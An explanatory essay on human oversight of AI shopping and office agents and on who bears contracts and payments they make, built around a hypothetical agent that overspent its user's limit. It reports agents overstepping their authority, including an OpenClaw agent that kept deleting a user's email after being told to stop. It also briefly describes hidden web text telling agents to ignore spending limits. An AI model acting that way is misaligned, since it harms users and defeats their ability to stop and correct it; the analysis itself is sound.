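The reviewer has to do this for every decision about a person before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the other decisions unreviewed. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and the HR manager looks at the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement, whereas only designing the system or entering the data does not.

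In another of the ICO's examples, which bears on standing permissions, a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and its system then accepts or rejects each card. The ICO treats this as the human's decision because the software only applies a simple rule. On that reasoning, a manager who tells a refund agent to refuse all claims after 30 days has decided those claims herself. If she tells it to refuse customers who seem dishonest, the agent has to evaluate each person, so the refusals are its own decisions. Real instructions will often fall between these two cases.

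The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). It will inform a statutory code that courts must take into account. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO gathered evidence from 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* describes employers who called their tools "decision support" although often no human was meaningfully involved, which makes the need for a code fairly clear.

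The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If an officer could have reviewed a decision but did not, that would be enough human involvement under this test, though not under the ordinary British one.

### California's reviewer

California's privacy regulator adopted a similar test for businesses. Under the definition of human involvement quoted in Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

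If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside the rules, and the business owes consumers none of the notices, explanations or opt-outs they would otherwise require. The regulator's first draft also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency narrowed this after public comments to simplify compliance and align with other jurisdictions. The agency also removed insurance and criminal justice from the list of significant decisions, which still includes lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

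A drawback of the narrower rule is that an applicant loses the right to opt out when a competent but deferential reviewer handles the file, even if that reviewer nearly always follows the software's recommendation. An EU court applying the SCHUFA ruling would at least ask how strongly the reviewer relied on the software. The Californian definition depends on whether the reviewer did the analysis, which is harder for an outsider to establish than how often she agreed with the software.

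### Oversight as a duty to design

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and will not apply to them before December 2027. Providers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" through a stop button or similar means. The safe-state requirement addresses cases where an agent is stopped partway through a task, such as after it has cancelled a traveller's flight but before it has booked another.

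These provisions cover interruption, reversal and shutdown. They do not generally require anyone to approve an output in advance, except in remote biometric identification, which picks out people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. In that case, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it.

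The second person helps only if the two checks are separate. If each reviewer spots 60% of false matches and they work independently, together they miss 16%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and follows it, they miss 40%, the same as one person alone. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya allows the two to come from different organisations and allows one of them to be the person operating the system. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are among the areas where a false match can do the most damage, but the requirement need not apply there if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

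*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check whether oversight works, from simple checklists to costly experiments. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but only an experiment can show whether people notice the problem and press the button in time.

### A checklist, and a screen for the coffee machine

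None of these laws obliges Ana to review her own shopping. The British and Californian tests concern organisations that make decisions about other people, and a household shopping agent would not normally be a high-risk system under the AI Act. Still, a user or deployer can borrow the tests, because they describe what it takes for a person to decide something: information, competence, time, power and a record. No legislature has set a minimum review time, but the other conditions imply that a reviewer needs time, since nobody can weigh the relevant facts in a second.

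In her own sorting, Ana reserved purchases above €300 for herself, so strictly the agent should have left the coffee machine in a basket for her to buy or ignore. Suppose she had let it ask for permission instead, and her phone showed "Your order is ready. Continue?" above a large green button and a 60-second countdown. The table compares that screen with a better one.

| What the reviewer needs | The poor screen | A better screen |
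|---|---|---|
| Information | Gives no price, product or seller | States that the machine costs €1,400, 14 times her limit per order, from a shop not on her list |
| Competence | "Continue" could mean paying or moving to the next page | States in plain words that she will pay now, and whether she can return the machine |
| Time | Hurries her with a countdown | Waits, and buys nothing if she does not answer |
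| Power | Offers only one clear choice | Offers "buy", "do not buy" and "change", and the card cannot pay without her answer |
| Record | Logs "approved" | Logs her answer, the time, and an exact copy of what she saw |

The last row matters if Ana later disputes the purchase. A log that reads "approved" proves that somebody tapped a button. A copy of the screen also shows what she could have known when she tapped it, and the times would show whether she had looked at it for one second or five minutes.

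Some designs treat silence as agreement. The agent might notify Ana that it will buy the machine in ten minutes unless she objects. She can stop the purchase, but if her phone is in another room, it goes ahead without anyone's approval. Such a notification would pass the test for the British intelligence services. However, the ICO's criteria and the Californian definition both require a person to actually review the decision, so an employer could not rely on a notification like this for a decision about an employee.

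Even with a better screen, Ana may not pay attention. The legal tests largely rest on the assumption that a person with the right information and powers will use them, but researchers have gathered evidence against that assumption for decades.

### What people do when software asks them

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviewed 41 policies. Some banned decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from research on human judgement that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies did harm by making flawed algorithms seem legitimate. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their oversight works before relying on it. His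 review concerned software that advised officials, and it predates agents that ask for permission many times an hour.

Automation bias can be strong even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. These radiologists had training, information and full power to disagree, so they would have met most items on the checklist.

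For agents, the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before each action that might matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

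The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from starting to stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user prevented a mistake. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption also requires the user to be present, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who stepped away briefly could miss all of it.

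Reversal may be more useful than those figures suggest. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though that would still be about 8,000 actions. The percentage is uncertain because a Claude model classified the actions and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. It also may not apply to other fields, since nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people keep old versions of their work.

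Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of individual permission requests. The rate alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless. Clearer signs of fatigue are that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

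The company also paid for an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

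Anthropic was arguing for "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and the user sees far fewer requests. That program blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring a person to approve everything as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, while bringing back all the interruptions.

There is reason to discount these results somewhat, since Anthropic sells the product and paid testers working on somebody else's code have less to lose than people working on their own. Boredom with the study may also account for part of the decline over a session. Even so, real users would have to be several times more attentive than the testers for step-by-step approval to be a strong safeguard. The study is also about programming commands, which can be hard to read, so Ana would probably do better with "€1,400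 for a coffee machine", at least the first few times.

Such a checker might catch far more errors in a company's decisions about people than an employee would, but it would not legally count as human involvement, whereas a tired employee who looked at every case might satisfy an inspector. Software can filter the cases so that a person gives proper attention to the few that remain, but for significant decisions about people the British test still requires a human to review each one.

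### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop, which shows how these powers can fail separately. She admitted that she had become overconfident because the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

The requirement for her prior approval existed only as an instruction in the model's working memory. Nothing in the mail account required her consent, so when the software lost the instruction, the requirement was lost too. She could not interrupt the agent from her phone. The only control that worked was killing its processes on the computer that ran it, and that came late.

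Accounts differ on the damage. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) refers to hundreds of deleted emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. The difference affects what Yue could still undo. If the messages went to a trash folder that keeps them for a month, she had time to restore them, but she could not recover them if the agent erased them for good.

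Afterwards the agent apologised and told her that it had saved a permanent rule to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. A rule stored in a file may last longer than one in a conversation, but it still works only if the model follows it. Before the incident, Yue had searched the agent's files and deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. Mail access without permission to delete would have protected her even if the agent ignored its instructions.

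Under the checklist, Yue had the information and more competence than almost any other user, but she lacked power when she needed it. Users should therefore test, before starting an agent, whether they can stop it from wherever they are likely to be.

### Giving the human the blame

If people approve almost everything, requiring their approval may do little except determine whom to blame. When a system fails and the nearest human takes the blame despite having barely controlled it, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

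A clerk who has to approve 400 orders from an AI purchasing agent in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, without breaks. If one turns out to be fraudulent, the log will show that he approved it. His employer has saved the cost of a slower process, and the agent's provider can say that a human made the final decision. Both can blame the clerk, who had the formal power to refuse the order but would have fallen behind if he had stopped to investigate.

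Approval duties give a named person a reason to be careful, but that helps only if the person has time to investigate, which the physician who signs refusals at the software's pace does not. Fear of blame may even encourage the clerk to refuse at random, or to approve quickly and hope nothing goes wrong. Responsibility should depend on the five items on the checklist. If the employer withheld the time or the information, the approval is better evidence of the employer's process than of the clerk's judgement.

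One response is for agents to ask for approval less often, with each request covering more work. Users of Claude Code rejected only 3% of individual requests, but 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval before starting a larger piece of work. People evidently read the plans, but they may reject them mostly because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not show that they would notice a dangerous one. A plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out, as Ana's refund did.

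Limits outside the model, such as a capped card, cover some of what a plan leaves out, and they still work after 50 requests, when a person approving each one might be tired. Anthropic's auto mode similarly has a class of actions that the checking software should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. For these, the user has to leave the mode or run the command herself. Such limits work best for acts that a machine can recognise by an amount, a recipient or a type of command. They are weaker against a defamatory review, unless the agent cannot post reviews at all.

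The third response is to put more of the duty on the provider, who decides what the approval screen contains, how often it appears and whether the stop button works. Article 14 does this for high-risk systems, but no equivalent duty covers the design of oversight for ordinary shopping and office agents, whose users have the least training and nobody to supervise them. A provider can test how well its own screen works, even if it cannot know what each user would want to approve. It can do what Anthropic's vendor did and insert harmless test requests that any attentive person should refuse. If it found that its users refused only one in seven of them, it could hardly keep describing their approval as the main safeguard.

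## Deciding whether the user is bound by the agent's contract

When an agent buys something its user never wanted, the seller will usually insist that there is a contract. A court must then decide whether the order was the user's own act, even though software placed it, and if so, whether a mistake undoes it. Modern statutes are fairly clear on the first question but leave most of the second to older contract law.

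Ana may owe the shop for the coffee machine even if her bank has to return the €1,400, because the bank's duty to refund her comes from payment law rather than contract law.

### The American statute

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to enact. It covers electronic agents, which it defines as programs "used independently to initiate an action" without review by a person. Under section 9, an electronic record is "attributable to a person if it was the act of the person". The commissioners explain in their official comment that a person's acts include those of her electronic agent, which they regard as her tool. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

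The commissioners had fairly simple software in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stocks run low. But they foresaw programs that might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

Section 10 covers errors in messages between the parties, but it does little to help Ana. It lets a person back out of a mistake they made while dealing with the other side's software, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. They can do so only if the software gave them no chance to correct the mistake, and they report it promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. This rule doesn't help Ana because she typed nothing. The commissioners treat a mistake by the electronic agent itself as a system error. If the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error, and only one of them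 followed the procedure, that party can escape the error. Otherwise the general law of mistake applies.

According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the Act, as has the District of Columbia. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* and the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* follow the model Act's wording, but DLA Piper (2021) warns that California has added many exemptions. New York has its own statute, which does not mention electronic agents. A federal law, E-SIGN, recognises contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it does not specify when an action is attributable.

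### The United Nations texts

The United Nations (2005) adopted a convention on electronic communications in international contracts. Under Article 12, nobody can deny the validity of a contract made by an automated system "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in its individual actions. The article does not settle who is bound by the contract. The convention applies only between parties in different countries and excludes purchases for personal, family or household purposes, so the shop could not use it against Ana.

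UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, lists 21 parties to the convention, including Singapore and Russia. China signed in 2006 but has not ratified. The United States, the UK and all EU member states are absent from the list. Australia is not a party either, but section 15C of its Electronic Transactions Act contains much the same rule, as Blycha and colleagues note.

UNCITRAL has also written model laws, which countries can copy or adapt. Its 1996 model law on electronic commerce attributes an automatic message to the person who programmed the system or for whom it was programmed. UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by that text. The rule fits a company with its own ordering software better than it fits Ana, who uses an agent that strangers built.

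Article 7 of the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, for example in the rules of a trading platform. Without one, an action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". In the guide published with the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. A user cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

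Article 8 can still release the user from the consequences. The other party may not rely on the agent's action if two conditions are both met:

- the user "could not reasonably have expected" it
- the other party "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the user did not expect it

The article is optional. Its drafters generally thought existing contract law could deal with surprises and that a special rule might interfere with that law, but some countries may want such a rule.

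The 1 September status overview from UNCITRAL (2026) lists no enactment of the 2024 law, but it does not yet have a column for that law. For now, the two articles are best treated as a proposal that courts and legislatures can borrow from.

A seller can rely on any of these rules only if it can find the user. Blycha and colleagues describe "orphan" agents whose deployer has dissolved, died or become anonymous. Until something like their proposed register exists, a seller worried about orphan agents can ask for payment in advance.

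### A seat for "not yet known"

In October 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered whose declaration it is when a computer issues one. A man had booked two seats on an airline's website and typed "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") as his companion's name. The site displayed a warning that names had to match the passengers' identity documents and could not be changed later. The booking system still accepted the entry, confirmed the booking and charged him for two people. When he tried to supply the name, the airline refused, and he later sued over the unused seat.

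The court held that the declaration came from the airline, which used the computer to communicate. The declaration's meaning therefore depended on what a person in the recipient's position could reasonably understand, not on how the software was likely to process the entry. Read that way, the airline had not agreed to carry an unnamed person, and the passenger lost the case.

The airline thus had to accept the confirmation as its own but was not bound to carry a second passenger. Ana cannot avoid being bound in the same way, because her shop received an order for one coffee machine at a stated price, which a human reader would understand exactly as the software did.

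*From Code to Consent* (Kern, 2026) reports that most German legal writers now treat an AI system as the user's tool. They argue that a user who puts the system to work shows a general intention to make the contracts it concludes. This solves the shop's problem but stretches the idea of intention. Ana did have a general intention to buy things through her agent, but only for up to €100 at two shops. Some countries have chosen other solutions. Kern describes a law in the United Arab Emirates that gives legal capacity to the technology while still holding the business that owns it responsible.

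### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mistake undid contracts that programs had made with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded through a program. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside prices, and most orders disappeared. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, for when orders ran short. The exchange's software then bought ether at that price on behalf of customers whose positions it was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

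Quoine argued that its customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known this. A contract can be void for such a mistake. Because programs do not know anything, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known between writing the program and the trades. They asked whether he had foreseen that someone would accept his price only by mistake, and whether he had meant to profit from that. The judges found that he had not, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them.

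Jonathan Mance disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Anyone offered 250 times the going rate would have recognised an error at once.

The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that they followed fixed steps. The programmer's knowledge is a much weaker guide with an AI agent, because its developers do not choose its individual purchases. Proskauer finds a similar difficulty in the American Act. According to the official comment on section 14, the intention to contract comes from the "programing and use of the machine", but one company may program an agent that someone else uses.

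Mance's approach would work better for AI agents because it doesn't require anyone to reconstruct a programmer's thoughts. It also resembles Article 8 of the model law, which covers what the other side should have realised. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for establishing a party's state of mind when software acts, but left this to judges.

### Two chatbots and their promises

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) began when Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not accept claims after travel, as he could have read on a page the chatbot linked to. A tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

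In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He received roughly what a binding promise would have given him, but the tribunal did not need to find that the airline had made one. Lawyers nonetheless often cite the case for the rule that a chatbot's promise binds the company.

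China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in a case that became widely known in January 2026. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot responded that the information was correct and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He showed that it was wrong and sued the provider for 9,999 yuan.

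The court dismissed Liang's claim. Software is not a person in Chinese law, so the chatbot could not make a promise of its own. The promise was not the provider's either, because the provider had not authorised the chatbot to make it, and neither the provider's conduct nor ordinary practice gave Liang reason to think the provider wanted to be bound. Liang also failed to show that the provider had been at fault, which would have been a separate ground for compensation.

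The two decisions are compatible because the companies had done quite different things. Air Canada put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its tickets, so a customer could naturally take an answer about fares as coming from the airline. The Chinese company offered a general text generator, and paying 100,000 yuan over a university campus had nothing to do with any service it sold. The legal grounds also differed. A company can be liable for careless information without intending to promise anything, but a contractual promise has to be attributable to the company.

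The results might well have been reversed if each chatbot had made the other's statement. The Canadian tribunal would have been very unlikely to award Moffatt a large prize because the airline's chatbot had bet on its own accuracy. If the Chinese company's customer-service chatbot had promised Liang a refund of his subscription, the company would have had a much weaker defence. Ana's order is more like the airline chatbot's answer than the bet, because it is ordinary for a person to buy a coffee machine with her own card.

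### Ana's purchase under three approaches

The shop charged its normal price, received the order in Ana's name, and knew nothing about her agent or its limits. Whether the contract binds her depends partly on how the court views the software.

If the agent is merely a tool, Ana placed the order and is bound by it unless she can undo the contract for mistake, which would be difficult. In 2005 the German Federal Court of Justice let a seller cancel the sale of a laptop after a person had chosen a price of €2,650 and software had changed it to €245. Ana's case is different because she had not chosen an order herself. Her agent made a bad choice, and courts seldom release people from contracts because they had bad reasons for making them. Even if a German court did release her, she would normally have to compensate the shop for money it had wasted by relying on the order.

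Agency law gives Ana a better chance of not being bound, if a court is willing to apply it to software by analogy. She gave the agent no actual authority to buy at this price or from this seller. Rida describes the usual European rule that an act beyond the agent's mandate does not bind the user unless the agent had apparent authority.

Apparent authority is hard to apply to a hidden agent. The shop did not see Ana save her card or set up the software, and probably thought she had placed the order herself. In a similar case in 2011, German judges held that a woman was not bound when her husband offered bar equipment for sale through her eBay account without her knowledge, even if she had been careless with her password. Ana's position is weaker because she gave her agent access on purpose. A court could decide either way, unless she has since approved the purchase by using the machine. If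 she wins, the shop cannot claim compensation from the agent, though it could from a person who had falsely claimed to have authority.

Under the model law, the order is attributed to Ana, and she has to meet both conditions of Article 8. Her written limit is good evidence that she could not reasonably have expected a purchase 14 times as large. Such unexpectedness may become harder to argue as people learn more about agents. Agents exceeded their authority in about a fifth of the runs in tests by Zhang and colleagues, and UNCITRAL treats what a user was told about the system as relevant to what she could expect.

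Ana would not meet the second condition, because a shop that sells coffee machines has no reason to suspect an order for one. A more unusual order would give the seller more reason to ask. In Proskauer's example, a user wants two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs. A pet shop could reasonably be expected to check such an order from a private address.

### If the shop could see the €100 limit

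The answer changes if Ana's order came with a digital certificate that showed her limit. The table assumes that the shop read it.

| Approach | The shop could not see the limit | The shop saw the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent as a tool | Ana is bound, with a weak claim of mistake | Ana can probably escape, because the shop knew of the mistake |
| Agency law by analogy | Uncertain, because it depends on apparent authority | Ana is not bound |
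| The model law's Article 8 | Ana is bound | The shop cannot rely on the order |

Making the limit visible therefore helps Ana more than winning the argument about what an AI agent is. But a shop's software may receive a certificate that nobody at the shop reads. Under Article 8 the shop is also responsible for what it should have known, which will depend on how common it is to check certificates. A court may excuse a small shop while certificates are rare, but it would have less reason to do so once standard checkout software can read them. The *Quoine* majority's approach could lead to a similar result, since a shop whose programmers chose to ignore certificates could hardly claim that it didn't know about the limit.

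*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests another route under the American Act, in which a verifiable chain of authority could serve as the parties' agreed security procedure. If the shop had agreed to check Ana's certificate but didn't, section 10 might let her avoid the order. But section 10 covers errors in transmission, and a court might decide that the shop received exactly the order the agent meant to send.

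A certificate also shows only what is written in it. If Ana has already spent €280 this month, a €90 order from a listed shop is within her per-order limit but puts her over her €300 monthly limit. The shop cannot know this unless something keeps a running total and shares it. She would probably have to pay for that order under any of the three approaches.

### The European Law Institute's rules

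The European Law Institute, an independent association that drafts proposals for legislators, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. The rules have no legal force of their own. Like the UNCITRAL text, they start from the principle that a consumer is responsible for the contracts her assistant makes. But they would also let her change the assistant's settings and prevent it from concluding a contract. They address conflicts of interest at the company that supplies the assistant, and attempts by sellers to manipulate it. Existing consumer protection law continues to apply when an assistant makes the purchase.

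The ability to block the contract would have helped Ana most. But if the agent's provider had left out that feature, the provider would be at fault, and it would be odd for the shop to lose its contract because of another company's poor design. If the shop had instead manipulated the agent, by hiding text on its page that told visiting agents to ignore their spending limits, it could not fairly claim to have relied on the resulting order.

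The Institute's work also covers contracts between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft that the Institute had not approved as of May. Standard terms suit a factory whose agent orders from the same ten suppliers every month, because the parties can agree in advance who bears the cost of an unexpected order. A household that buys once from an unfamiliar shop has no opportunity to do this.

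### Sending the machine back

Ana's simplest way out may be her right to withdraw from the purchase, which does not depend on who made the decision. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys goods online from a business can withdraw within 14 days of receiving them without giving a reason, and then has another 14 days to send them back. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but Ana usually pays for the return. She must also cover any loss in value from using the machine more than she could have when trying it in a shop. If the return costs €25, she loses that amount instead of disputing €1,400.

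The withdrawal period can be up to 12 months longer if the shop failed to tell her about the right. Since June 2026, traders who sell through a website or app have had to provide an online withdrawal function, which an agent could presumably use.

Another rule in the Directive is harder to apply to agents. The shop must get the consumer to acknowledge expressly that her order requires payment, usually with a clearly labelled button. If it does not, she is not bound by the order. On a strict reading, an agent's click would not count as her acknowledgement. Ana would then not be bound by the order for the coffee machine, but she would not be bound by any order for the detergent she had asked for either, and shops would soon refuse to deal with agents. Treating the agent's click as hers seems more workable, as long as she keeps the right to withdraw.

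That right does not cover purchases from private sellers, goods made to order, food that spoils quickly, or hotel rooms, hire cars, catering and leisure services booked for a particular date. It probably would not cover a dinner reservation like Jason Yeh's. For services, the 14 days run from the day the contract is made, so the period could end before the user sees the first charge for a subscription the agent took out.

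The UK has kept the 14-day right. China gives consumers seven days to return most goods bought online. The United States has no general federal right to return an online purchase, though many shops accept returns voluntarily. An American user whose agent bought from a shop that doesn't accept returns would have to rely on the rules about attribution and mistake, which mostly favour the shop.

### Protecting the shop or the user

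The shop has a strong claim to protection because it could not see Ana's limits. She chose the agent, benefits from it when it works, and could have given it a card with a €100 cap. If private limits counted against sellers, users could also abuse them. If the same machine went on sale for €1,100 a week later, Ana could cite an old €100 limit to get out of the purchase, but the shop could not get out of it in a similar way if the price had risen. Sellers might respond by excluding agents or requiring a human to confirm every order. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of what it does.

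That principle is more convincing for companies than for households. Ana cannot inspect the software or negotiate with its provider. Proskauer notes that providers of early agentic devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and required users to cover claims arising from their use. If such terms are valid, a user who has to pay the shop may be unable to recover the money from the provider, which could have prevented the purchase. A shop, unlike Ana, can spread the cost of occasional returns across all its customers.

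The law could resolve much of this conflict by distinguishing the shop's costs from its expected profit. If the shop spent €60 on delivering and collecting the machine and has to sell the opened box for €100 less, relying on the order cost it €160. A rule could let Ana cancel if she acts promptly, pays that sum and proves that she set the limit before the purchase. The proof would have to be a dated record that she could not alter later, because otherwise the rule would be open to the abuse that shops fear. German law already works similarly for the mistakes it recognises.

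This compromise fails when the seller cannot resell what it has sold. A hotel that kept a room empty for Ana has lost nearly the whole price by the time she cancels, so either she or the hotel must bear almost all of the loss. She could easily have prevented it by setting a spending cap, which is a good reason to hold her to the booking. If the hotel's system received her limit but did not apply it, the hotel could have prevented the loss even more easily.

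## Allocating the loss from a payment the user did not want

Whether or not the sale binds Ana, the rules between her and her bank or card issuer determine who bears the loss from the coffee machine payment. The main question is whether she authorised this particular transfer. If she did not, the rules set her share of the loss in specific amounts.

A refund from the bank does not cancel a valid sale. If the sale was not binding but she authorised the payment, the bank owes her nothing and she has to recover the money from the shop. In practice, the payment rules often decide who bears the loss, because they determine who holds the money during the dispute, and a shop may not think €1,400 is worth a lawsuit.

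### American debit cards

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing regulation, Regulation E, cover debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The bank must prove that a transfer was authorised.

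When a thief uses a lost or stolen card, the owner's share depends on how quickly she reports the loss. She pays at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 if she takes longer. There is no cap on transfers that take place more than 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing the problem, if an earlier report would have prevented them. Her share is

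*L* = min(500, min(50, *a*) + *b*) + *c*

where *a* is what the thief takes before the two days are over, *b* is what he takes between then and the end of the 60 days, and *c* is what he takes after that and before she reports it. In an example from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, a thief steals a card on Monday and the owner notices the same day but waits until Friday to report it. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The sum of $50 and $600 exceeds the cap, so she pays $500.

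The 60-day deadline is the most dangerous for people who leave their shopping to software and stop reading their statements. Suppose a hacker steals Ana's card details and charges $200 on the 15th of every month from January, and the first statement goes out on 31 January. If she notices on 1 June, she bears the full $400 charged in April and May, even if the bank refunds the earlier charges.

An AI agent does not fit this definition well. The text of Regulation E on Lexaris defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", so software cannot be the "person other than the consumer". If the agent is only Ana's tool, she made the transfer herself and it cannot be unauthorised. If the company that runs the agent made the transfer, it did so with access that Ana had given it. Regulation E excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", until she tells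 the bank that this person may no longer make them. An official comment applies the exclusion to a relative or colleague who spends more than the consumer allowed, and makes her fully liable. Ana's €100 limit therefore does not make the transfer unauthorised in either case.

Ana would be better off if the law treated the payment as one made by a thief. The exclusion does not cover someone who obtains the card by fraud or robbery. If hidden text on a web page makes the agent send Ana's card number to a criminal, who then uses it, that is ordinary theft. But if the text makes the agent itself buy something, the bank can argue that the agent used the access Ana had given it. A court would have to decide whether the criminal "initiated" the payment by manipulating the software.

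Lawyers disagree about how much of this is settled. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats disputes between users and banks as "largely settled". In its view, a user who hands over her credentials is responsible for whatever follows, unless she revoked the access or the bank broke its own security procedures. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for American retail banks, calls the exclusion's application to AI agents "unclear, at best". Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, fears that banks may unwittingly end up covering losses from agents' mistakes. Goodwin's view is persuasive when an agent misreads its instructions, because the comment on relatives and colleagues covers much the same situation. It is weaker when a criminal has taken control of the agent, because the user never gave the criminal access.

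The requirement that the consumer receive no benefit is also a problem with shopping agents, because what they buy goes to the consumer, whereas a thief keeps what he buys. If Ana keeps the coffee machine, she can hardly argue that the payment brought her no benefit, so she should leave it in its box and offer to return it.

### American credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, even if the holder reports it late. However, the use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Chargeflow (2026), which sells payment-dispute software, says this test is untried for AI agents.

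With a credit card, though not with a debit card, Ana can argue that the agent had no apparent authority, because the shop never saw her give it anything. But another official comment makes a cardholder liable if she gives her card to a relative or colleague who exceeds the authority she gave, and a court could easily treat the agent the same way. However, the commentary also counts a transaction initiated through fraud as unauthorised, and that wording fits a malicious web page better than Regulation E's exception for a stolen card does.

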